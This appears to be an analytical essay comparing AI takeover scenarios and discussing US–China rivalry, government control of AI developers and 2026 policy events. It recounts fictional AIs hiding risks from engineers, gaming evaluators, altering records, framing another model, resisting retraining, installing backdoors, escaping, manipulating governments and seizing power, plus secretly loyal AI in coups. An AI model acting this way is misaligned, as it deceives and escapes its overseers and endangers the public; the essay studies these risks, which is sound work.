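In the AI Futures Project scenario, the pressure to deploy flawed models comes mainly from competition between American companies. In spring 2027, executives argue about whether to sell their newest agents before engineers have fixed the faults. Those in favour win, because being first brings the revenue and investment the companies need to keep building data centres. A hospital network then has NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 update the software that dispenses medication. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four intensive care patients die. Its records show that it had identified the risk of an overdose and didn't tell the engineers.

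NeuroMorph responds fairly responsibly. It withdraws Neuro-2, raises the share of its computing power spent on safety from 4 to 9 per cent, and puts the next model through more alignment training. The training seems to work, but the company can't rule out that Neuro-3 has just become better at hiding its faults. It deploys Neuro-3 internally anyway, because OpenBrain's lead is growing. This decision is nearly the same as the one in the invented case at the start, except that the feared rival is American and nobody mentions China.

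Elaris Labs faces the same pressure but fares better. At first its models reason in readable text, because misbehaviour was harder to catch in its experiments with "neuralese", a denser internal code that people can't read. It falls behind and eventually switches to neuralese, after borrowing NeuroMorph's methods for examining a model's inner workings. Its new model, Elara-3, is mostly aligned. Competition pushed both companies towards less transparent models, but it did not determine whether those models were safe.

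The scenario's author believes that a closer race makes companies devote less to alignment, yet gave this effect little weight. In AI 2027, OpenBrain already devotes only about 3 per cent of its computing power to alignment, so closer competition could reduce that share only slightly. This is a reasonable modelling choice, but it weakens the case for blaming the race. OpenBrain devotes that little despite a comfortable lead over its domestic rivals, so optimism or habit might explain the figure as well as fear does.

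The author also expects the rush to market to reduce some dangers. Because companies sell powerful models early, the public sees what they can do. Unemployment and the hospital deaths make voters and officials more willing to act when someone leaks the memo about Agent-4. In AI 2027, the most capable models stay inside OpenBrain for longer, so outsiders have less warning.

Take-off, a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, starts from the assumption that developers are under pressure to deploy. They consider any delay that might give a rival six months unacceptable, so they run only minimal checks before release. By late 2027, a small team at FrontierAI, the leading American company, suspects that its models are playing along with their evaluators, because their behaviour has become too perfect. Executives dismiss the worry, and researchers who persist face slower security clearances,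 demotions and poor reviews.

Nobody in that episode mentions China. The company's leaders want superintelligence as soon as possible and can point to systems that work. Rivalry has a clearer effect about a year later, when the Chinese company UnboundAI debates whether to publish its most powerful models for anyone to use. Despite serious internal concerns, UnboundAI publishes two of the three versions of its new model, Sage, because FrontierAI's Pantheon model is spreading quickly and UnboundAI fears that American firms will come to dominate the world. A terrorist group later uses one of the published versions to plan a biological attack, which the authorities only just contain.

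Distrust between rivals can also make a government more careful. In Arms race, China steals American models in 2027 but uses them only to speed up its own work. It won't put them directly into its military systems because it worries that the Americans have tampered with the training data. A government may be more reluctant to give up a model of its own that it suspects, because it has more invested in that model and a less obvious reason to be wary than it would with a rival's.

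### Stopping after the danger appears

Rivalry does not always prevent a halt. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the American government shuts down Agent-4 even though it fears losing the race to China. After a whistleblower leaks a memo, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other under the supervision of the Department of Energy. In a week the AIs run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Agent-4 has already altered its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the results look ambiguous to human scientists. But the official report concludes that a misaligned model at this level could probably resist retraining, and the White House decides that it can't run an AI that is more likely than not to be misaligned.

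The decision is easier than the one in AI 2027 because the United States has another good model. OpenBrain must stop using Agent-4, but Elaris can keep using Elara-3 under strict controls. China, which stole Agent-4, also freezes its copies, partly because its own model is almost as capable by then. Agent-4 reasons that these two countries would lose less than others by giving it up, because only they have a real alternative. Close domestic competition pushed NeuroMorph to take a risk in August, but also makes it easier for the United States as a whole to stop using one model in October.

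Shutting down Agent-4 still sets the United States back. By November it is behind China for the first time, although this is partly because Agent-4 secretly helped DeepCent before the shutdown. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which then devotes 20 per cent of its computing power to alignment and control.

Kokotajlo, who helped choose the events, comments that the later upheaval and treaty feel a bit too fast and optimistic, and that the United States might have kept racing. He still takes them seriously because similar things often happen in his group's tabletop exercises. A more sceptical reader commented that the public would forget four hospital deaths within days, and that it might take about 10,000 deaths to shift opinion.

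In Diplomacy, a scenario by the Centre for Future Generations, governments respond to a visible accident with only a partial halt. FrontierAI's model Nova secretly installs back doors in the company's systems while helping with security. A later copy finds one of them, escapes and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams, before the authorities shut it down. In 2029 EthosAI, the most cautious American company, asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain capability. It wants the ban to include models that companies use only internally, because people could lose control of a model while training it.

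The American president's advisers disagree about whether AI or China is the greater threat. Both presidents refuse to stop research completely because they fear technological domination. Instead, they agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models and to ban the largest open-source ones. Each government can check the other's compliance because releases are public. But the companies continue their internal research, which EthosAI had warned about. The two rivals can still reach an agreement, but their rivalry pushes it towards the restrictions that are easiest to verify.

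In the worse ending of Diplomacy, the ban on releases also keeps foreign safety institutes and university researchers from studying the newest models. By 2031 the Americans want the scientific advantage those models offer, and the President lets FrontierAI run a limited number of research agents in classified government data centres for a year. China does the same within days. Neither country has solved alignment, and both have models whose reasoning nobody can read.

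Verification is also the stated obstacle in Arms race. In July 2028 China proposes that both countries pause military AI, and links the offer to what it will do about Taiwan. The United States replies that a pause without reliable checks would be meaningless. In one ending, China invades Taiwan a month later. In the other, it blockades the island and threatens nuclear action, and the United States agrees to pause some military programmes if China does the same. The American government accepts a deal it still can't verify once the alternative looks like nuclear war, and neutral countries arrange inspections of data centres and chip factories afterwards.

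Amadori and colleagues assume that cooperation fails, so their work can't provide evidence that rivalry prevents it. They argue that a losing state is most likely to attack when it can see its rival pulling away, either because progress is predictable or because the rival's research is visible. Negotiated inspections that revealed a growing lead without limiting it could therefore make war more likely.

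### What a misaligned AI gains from divided governments

Agent-4's escape is the fullest example of an AI exploiting rivalry. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its aims, but decides against simply copying itself out of OpenBrain because it would have little computing power and no allies. Instead, it uses its large role in OpenBrain's security to let the next Chinese theft succeed and cover the traces. In China it gains computing power, an excuse if anyone finds it there, and a partner in DeepCent's equally misaligned model, Deep-1. The two AIs deceive the people at DeepCent and merge their operations.

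After both governments have stopped running Agent-4, it posts copies of itself across the internet and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries. It claims that the Americans shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It offers to help these countries catch up, and it offers personal and political gain to leaders who might be tempted. This works because governments that already fear the United States find the accusation plausible. The Chinese leadership had come to believe much the same thing, with Deep-1's encouragement.

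The United States offers to share 15 per cent of its AI computing power with countries that let American inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4, and it opens its own data centres to foreign inspection. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse because they would still depend on the United States. Amadori and colleagues explain why a middle power might feel trapped. Its usual strategy would be to back a superpower and hope for the best, which they call the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war, and even then its ally would have no protection against the superpower. Such a country would be receptive to an AI that offered to make it powerful in its own right.

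Agent-4 and Deep-2, as Deep-1 is now called, then try to turn the tension into war. They estimate only about a 10 per cent chance of taking over, most of which depends on setting people against one another. In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the Americans keep advancing. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further, so the two AIs settle for a secret bargain. Deep-2 will receive half of outer space and Agent-4 a quarter, while Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. A treaty shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for a few months. Consensus-1 later enforces both the treaty and the bargain, much as in AI 2027.

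In this ending, people keep the Earth but lose three quarters of everything beyond it. Whether that is a takeover depends on how much control over the distant future counts. The author also thinks the deal could plausibly break down and lead to world war, but chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out.

War fears matter even more in Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). A misaligned AI from an American company provokes a war between the United States and China, then releases biological weapons. The AI benefits from the hostility between the two countries, though neither government wants it to.

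In Take-off, AI systems take over outright but make little use of international rivalry to do so. Rivalry matters earlier, when it encourages governments to back their companies and companies to hand over more work to AI. By 2030 AI runs entire organisations, with people approving its recommendations. In early 2032 small drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within a day, and the leaders' replacements all promote the same plan to build more robots. The AIs have conflicting goals, so they negotiate and build a common successor, Descendent, which leaves people a protected area about the size of North America.

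Arms race has the opposite combination, with state rivalry but no AI takeover. Both armies automate much of their command, and in the war ending they launch retaliatory strikes within seconds and with very little human oversight. These conditions would be very favorable to a misaligned AI, but none appears. The Centre for Future Generations built this scenario around whether US–China tensions would escalate into conflict. It also considered varying other factors, such as the success of alignment, and moved variations that didn't make enough difference to justify a separate story into other scenarios. The lack of a takeover therefore probably reflects how the think tank divided up its material, and is weak evidence that state-run projects would be safer.

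Amadori and colleagues treat loss of control as the result of a race, but don't describe an AI manipulating rival governments. Their outcomes fit well with a comparison from Rendall and colleagues, in which a state with a decisive advantage could replace today's world of independent powers with a hierarchy, and an AI that escaped control might put itself at the top instead. In either case, the race would have produced the advantage.

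| Scenario | Rivals and gap | Government's part | Pushes people to deploy a doubtful model? | Prevents a halt? | Gives an AI something to exploit? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Three US companies a month apart; China over six months behind | Oversight, then a forced merger | Yes, between US companies | No, both governments stop Agent-4 | Yes, foreign hosts and war fears | AIs receive three quarters of space |
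| *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* | Superpowers; leader's advantage grows | Heavy sponsorship | No such decision described | Assumed | Not described | Domination, loss of control or war |
| Centre for Future Generations: Diplomacy | US and China; no fixed gap | Limits releases, keeps research going | Yes, in the worse ending | Partly, research continues | No | No takeover |
| Centre for Future Generations: Arms race | US and China; level after a theft, then US ahead | Runs secret projects | Safety neglected, but no model under suspicion | Yes, until a nuclear crisis in one ending | No | War or armed stand-off |
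| Centre for Future Generations: Take-off | US and Chinese companies, often months apart | Backs national champions | Yes, by assumption | Leaders ignore a domestic rival's plea; no talks on a halt | Barely | Takeover in one of two endings |

### Shared authors and a shared assumption

The scenarios probably agree more than they would if their writers had worked independently, partly because they share contributors and sources. Kokotajlo and Lifland co-wrote AI 2027, played a large part in selecting the events of the 2026 scenario, and gave feedback to the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre also used AI 2027's computing power estimates as a benchmark for its own projections and studied an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 looks like*, as a model.

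In both Arms race and AI 2027, only about 200 people know the American secret, China gathers its researchers beside a large power plant, and Chinese spies wait for a better model because they expect only one chance to steal it. The Americans then answer the theft with cyberattacks. Given these shared details, the two scenarios aren't independent predictions, whichever influenced the other. The think tank notes that its advisers' help doesn't imply endorsement. One adviser, Ó hÉigeartaigh, was sceptical about the US–China race, so the advisers didn't all start with the same view of politics.

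Three works now end with AIs building a successor to enforce their bargain. The 2026 scenario takes Consensus-1 from AI 2027, as its author admits. The author had tried two other endings that didn't work, and can't say whether the resemblance reflects something about reality or a lack of imagination. Descendent in Take-off is much the same idea, although the AIs that make it share only the goal of not destroying one another.

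Workshops also overlap with the scenarios. Staff from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada advised the Centre for Future Generations. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* lists among the main risks war caused by accelerating competition between AI superpowers, national decline from adopting AI too slowly, and the displacement of human decision-makers from adopting it too much. A government trying to escape one of the last two dangers could run into the other.

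The most influential assumption is that AI will soon automate its own development, because a lead of a few months is decisive only if progress is extremely fast. The Centre for Future Generations started with all 512 combinations of its nine factors and discarded those it thought unrealistic. One rule, which covers a quarter of the combinations, removed any arms race in which AI had not sped up AI research at least threefold. The think tank reasoned that governments would otherwise not treat AI as a security priority. In its Plateau scenario, progress stalls, officials conclude that AI won't bring a decisive military advantage, and talk of an arms race fades. The think tank therefore built the link between rapid progress and fierce rivalry into its scenarios, so they can't be used as evidence for it. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that their work also depends on rapid progress, and say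 the future becomes harder to predict if progress levels off.

Many people reject this picture. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* contrasts people who expect the winner to take everything with people who see a standard technological race, in which countries compete for fairly ordinary economic and strategic reasons. Research from RAND models competing blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. The gap between blocs grows irreversibly under some conditions, but under others they converge, which gives some grounds for caution about the winner-take-all view. A state that expected to catch up would have less reason to attack its rival.

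Some writers also think that competition could make the world safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve strategic stability. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* takes a similar position. But stability between states wouldn't guarantee control over AI, since two governments could avoid war while both relied on systems they didn't understand. A takeover scenario by someone who expects an ordinary technology race would better test how much rivalry matters, because its author would need another reason for people to keep using a model they distrust.

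## Does government control make a takeover more or less likely?

Governments in the takeover scenarios usually gain control of AI companies late and in a hurry, after a theft, a leak or an accident. Some American writers and officials would prefer their government to take control earlier and deliberately, mostly because of China. Whether that would make an AI takeover less likely depends on how officials used their control, since they could either stop an untrusted model or keep it running over its makers' objections.

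### Proposals for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known forecast of a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. In the part called "The Project", he predicts that the United States will look passive until AI is about to match people at every cognitive task, and that the government will then take the lead very quickly. He expects the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He doesn't think the state needs to own them, and he compares them to defence firms such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which stay private but build what the Pentagon orders. The core researchers would work at a secure site under a government chain of command, so the project would be near the top of the ladder of state involvement even if shareholders kept their shares.

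Aschenbrenner's reasons are partly about safety. He doubts that a start-up could protect its models from a foreign intelligence service, or make sound decisions while AI was rapidly improving itself. He also thinks a comfortable lead over China would leave time for caution.

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, published 32 recommendations. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the first was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. According to a comment on the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), one clause covers long-term contracts under which the government would pay AI, cloud and data centre companies to move faster. That would make the government a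 very large customer. The proposal would give officials money and priority more than any new power to stop a model.

In *Soft Nationalization*, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predict a more gradual change. They expect Washington to use more and more policy levers as its security worries grow, until the line between regulation and nationalisation blurs. They think some combination of levers would satisfy the government in nearly all cases, and that it would nationalise a company outright only as a last resort. They are predicting this, not recommending it. In reply to a commenter, one of them said the government probably wants only certain types of control. Officials who cared mainly about preventing theft and getting military access might therefore settle for those and leave the company to decide what to do about a model that behaved suspiciously.

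Others doubt that a government project is inevitable. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI with electricity, explosives, steel and computing. Armies depend on these technologies, but the American government mostly buys them from private firms because large-scale nationalisation is costly and isn't needed to keep secrets or stay ahead. The comparison works if AI spreads as gradually as electricity did, but Aschenbrenner predicts a sudden jump that would give whoever makes it first a decisive advantage, which electricity never gave anyone.

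### What control could prevent

Protection against theft is probably the strongest argument for a government role. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Government agencies can vet staff and counter foreign spies in ways that companies can't. In AI 2027, preventing the theft of Agent-2 might have given OpenBrain time to investigate Agent-4.

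The same report warns that a national project would be difficult to set up and secure. Soviet spies worked inside the original Manhattan Project despite its military guards, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. A single project would also put everything a spy might want in one place.

Government control could also end competition between domestic companies. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, NeuroMorph deploys a model it doubts because another American company is pulling ahead. A merger would remove that pressure. How much this helps depends on which rival limits the leader's caution. The formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, s = Δ/e, gives a rough idea when applied to one rival at a time. Here Δ is the lead as a fraction of the four months a full investigation takes.

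| Rival | Lead | Enmity (e) | Safety the leader can afford (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, mild rivalry | 1 month | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| Domestic, bitter rivalry | 1 month | 1 | 0.25 |
| Foreign | 2 months | 1 | 0.5 |

If the domestic companies would only mildly mind losing to one another, the foreign rival sets the limit at 0.5, and a merger alone doesn't change it. If they are bitter rivals, a merger raises the limit from 0.25 to 0.5. A merger could also lengthen the lead over the foreign rival by pooling chips and researchers, as the forced sale of computing power does in AI 2027's slowdown ending. It could shorten that lead if officials managed the research badly.

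A government that can halt every developer on its territory can also offer a foreign state a deal and hold its own companies to it. In AI 2027, the President needed some control over OpenBrain to deliver the pause that China wanted. He had that control but refused to pause. A government project makes a halt possible, but the officials in charge may be less willing to halt than a company's safety team, especially if they spend most of their time thinking about the rival.

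### What control could make worse

Secrecy is the clearest way government control would hurt alignment. A developer that distrusts its model needs people with different ideas to examine it, and in AI 2027's slowdown ending, several dozen outside researchers help expose Agent-4. In a classified project, each of them would need a security clearance, which most foreigners can't get. Whistleblowers would risk prison as well as their jobs. A leaked memo leads to the Oversight Committee in AI 2027 and to the shutdown of Agent-4 in the 2026 scenario, so both stories rely on someone able and willing to leak, and a military project would have fewer such people.

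A government project might also alarm the rival state. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account helps create the dangerous world he claims only to describe. It draws on Nathan Sears, who in 2023 attributed the twentieth century's failure to remove existential threats to a habit of treating them as matters of national defence, which crowded out concern for humanity as a whole. If Washington announced a programme to race for artificial general intelligence, Beijing would know that the American state was racing, which company announcements leave uncertain. Beijing might then consider sabotage, as Katzke and Futerman expect of a threatened state in *The Manhattan Trap*. The announcement would add little if Chinese leaders already assume that American companies work for the Pentagon. It would do the most damage if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the race between the two countries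 is still partly a fiction.

A defence project would probably also have the armed forces among its first users. That could give an untrusted model access to weapons and classified networks, and commanders who came to rely on it would resist giving it up. But armed forces have more practice than software companies at distrusting their own equipment. American nuclear launch procedures, for example, require at least two people to act together. An army that applied the same habit to AI might deploy it more cautiously than a company competing for customers, although in both endings of AI 2027 the pressure of an arms race weakens such habits.

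Putting one group in command removes a way of catching mistakes, because a single project might have only one family of models, all with the same hidden fault. In the 2026 scenario, the American government would have found it much harder to give up Agent-4 without Elara-3, a second company's model. But every extra project is another chance for something to go wrong. If each of three projects had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of an AI, there would be about a 27 per cent chance of at least one doing so (1 − 0.9³). Having several projects is safer only if the others can contain the one that fails.

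### One project or several

Researchers at Forethought, an Oxford research organisation, weighed many of these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect a single project to reduce racing among Western companies, but find the effect on the race with China unclear, because China might respond by trying harder. They are also unsure about theft, since one project would be easier to guard but would attract more determined attacks. They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because its leaders would have no comparable competitors, so they tentatively guess that centralising would be bad overall. They recommend working on safeguards that would help under either arrangement rather than pushing for one.

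People's views on whether government control makes a takeover more likely depend on how hard they think alignment is. Someone who thinks it is very hard has more reason to want a single national project, which could pause without a domestic competitor overtaking it, and would accept some concentration of power in return. Someone who expects AI to obey its operators will worry more about who controls it. The race with other countries doesn't settle the question, because a national project might use its longer lead either to investigate a suspicious model or to press its advantage.

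### When people seize power with AI

In a human power grab, unlike in an AI takeover, the AI systems do what some person wants, and that person uses them to take or keep power illegitimately. Better alignment could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover while making a power grab easier.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined power grabs in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone attempting a coup has so far needed many helpers, and soldiers or officials who refuse to cooperate can stop it. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would raise the risk:

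- An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader instead of to the law or the institution.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

A secret government project could supply all of them, though so could a company with a large lead.

In one of their examples, the head of an AI company orders its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, which then build the same loyalty into military systems. Agent-4's plan in AI 2027 is almost identical, except that Agent-5 would be loyal to Agent-4.

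A human power grab could lead to an AI takeover. To hide a planted loyalty, the plotters would have to weaken or avoid the tests that look for hidden aims, and the weakened tests would also miss aims that nobody had planted. They would want to get rid of colleagues who asked questions, including the people most likely to notice misalignment. A leader who had replaced his army with AI would have nobody to turn to if it stopped obeying. A misaligned AI could help such a leader while their interests matched, much as Agent-4 offers foreign politicians personal and political gain after it escapes.

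Danger from AI can also lead to a human power grab. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the unelected Oversight Committee gains its power partly through measures meant to deal with an untrustworthy AI. A government that had just discovered a rogue system would have an unusually good excuse for emergency powers, and the officials using them might be slow to give them up.

Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, which would help against both dangers. They also want AI systems to refuse to assist a coup. Such a system would sometimes disobey the person in charge, and a government may regard that as a defect.

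### How far governments had gone by late 2026

A dispute over such refusals reached the American courts in 2026. The Pentagon began using Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, in March 2025, and in September it demanded the model for "all lawful uses". According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

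In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of the statutes, ruling that it violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that its motives didn't matter under the statute.

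Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

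On the ladder of state involvement, the Pentagon was acting as a customer, although an unusually forceful one. It couldn't make Anthropic remove the restrictions, and the ruling doesn't bar the company from working with the rest of the federal government. The immediate result was less military use of Claude, but military use of AI may grow in the longer term if the Pentagon turns to suppliers that impose fewer limits. The restrictions also concerned misuse by people, so the case offers little direct evidence about misalignment. But if the reasons for a restriction don't matter, a developer that limits its model because it doubts the model's loyalty might receive the same label.

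#### Release of new models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave the government a larger part in decisions about AI releases by signing Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order doesn't let the government approve or block a launch.

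Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release without the new order. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person, anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could use the company's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government acted after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way around the safeguards that separate Fable from the more dangerous Mythos. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the extension of export controls to AI models and to access to them unprecedented.

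The Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, according to a letter described in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. OpenAI complied, but its chief executive Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers".

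The letter was the strongest American intervention of the year. It rested on ordinary export law, yet for nearly three weeks it gave the government as much control over who could use two commercial models as emergency powers would have. The episode supports the claim that a government can halt a model quickly when it wants to. In this case, the government acted because foreigners might use the models for cyberattacks. Officials who worried mainly about foreign access could have left a misaligned model alone if only Americans used it. The licence rule, like the clearances in AI 2027, also excluded foreign staff regardless of what they worked on.

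Officials finished the review framework by the start of August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies needn't publish the results or even disclose that they took part. Altman said, however, that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model. A group led by the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, designed the framework, so the arrangement fits the security partner's rung.

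The secrecy has both critics and defenders. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release. She thinks AI reviews could work like export rules, which have long had published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, and classified testing methods. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* presents the opposite argument, that because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start in cyber defence and offence, which it would want to keep private anyway. If that is right, the reviews are also a route to early military use, and they do not help outsiders find misalignment.

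#### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

AI company leaders signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Trump called its commitments "morally binding", but they are voluntary, and AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes them as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord gives the government less legal power than a regulator has.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days to report on risks and recommend a role for the federal government. The questions in its charter include whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan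 Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting it commissioned a study of three areas, including model control and accountability, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton described the government as "the cop on the beat" and told Anthropic to help repair websites that its AI agents had affected during testing. The Force can so far only make recommendations, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised its lack of authorisation from Congress. The Force is also meant to keep America ahead. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and the committee in *AI 2027* keeps Agent-4 for much the same reason.

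The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. The targets listed in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) are foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters, and do not include an AI acting on its own.

#### China's controls

China had binding rules for its developers earlier. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require companies to register algorithms and undergo a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public in China. Chinese law therefore applies mainly at release, as the American reviews do.

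The Chinese government can also steer companies informally, without publishing its guidance, as The Cairo Review points out. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. These powers make the government something between a regulator and a joint manager, although outsiders can't easily tell how often officials use them. In AI 2027 the Chinese government merges the companies into one national project, but neither the measures nor the reported travel advice does that.

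| Measure | Date | Legal force | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | 4 March 2026; one of two versions survives on appeal | Binds the department and its contractors | Customer |
| Review before release, Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Security partner |
| Export licence for Mythos and Fable | 12–30 June 2026 | Binding on one company | Regulator in law, close to emergency director in effect |
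| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Below regulator |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | Advisory | None yet |
| China's generative AI measures | Since 15 August 2023 | Binding on public services | Regulator, with informal direction |

None of these measures clearly gives officials the power to decide the hypothetical case at the start, in which a company is unsure whether to keep using a model it has doubts about for its own research. The secret American framework may come closest. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing what unnamed sources told Axios, reports that companies limit their own employees' use of a new model during the 30-day review. If so, the review does affect internal deployment, but a company can decline to take part.

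A president could also use the Defense Production Act. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites the act's powers to make companies accept defence contracts and to control the supply of essential materials and services. Those powers seem better suited to demanding more work from an AI company than to making it switch off a model.

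## Have governments and AI companies behaved as the scenarios assume?

Most of the scenarios depend on the American and Chinese governments both wanting to reach superintelligence first, and on a developer continuing to use a model it doubts because a rival is close behind. Events up to early December 2026 only partly support each assumption. American companies are racing one another towards AI that can improve itself, but it isn't clear that the Chinese state has joined the race. OpenAI and Anthropic have both interrupted work on their most capable models even though a competitor could have gained from the delay.

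### The case that the race is a story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the US–China race began as a fiction. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, is about technology companies as power brokers in the race. One of the co-authors, the journalist Yi-Ling Lu, presents much of the argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

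Lu dates American fears about Chinese AI to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used those fears to argue for public money and lighter regulation. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that OpenAI would need billions in public money because China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Opponents of a 2024 Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models told voters it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions for the American government's 2025 AI plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of proposals ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules.

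The story could be true even though companies profit from it, just as arms manufacturers profited from the Cold War while the Soviet Union really was building missiles. Lu's evidence about China's plans is stronger. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and concentrates on spreading AI through industry to help an economy with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only in a cautious phrase about exploring ways to develop it. State planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Lu also found no concerted state effort to centralise computing power, which a national AGI project would need. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders commit to such a project in mid-2026.

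Scott Kennedy, an expert on the Chinese economy, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races rather than one and care most about using AI in manufacturing, robots and connected devices. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If so, the pressure on American developers comes mostly from one another and from what they believe about China.

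### What American leaders mean by winning

American politicians often talk about the AI race. On 14 September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that rushing AI rules into law would lose the race. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports all three remarks. Cruz's preference makes sense only if the robots obey orders. Otherwise it hardly matters who built them, which is why the formal models give everyone the same payoff after a disaster.

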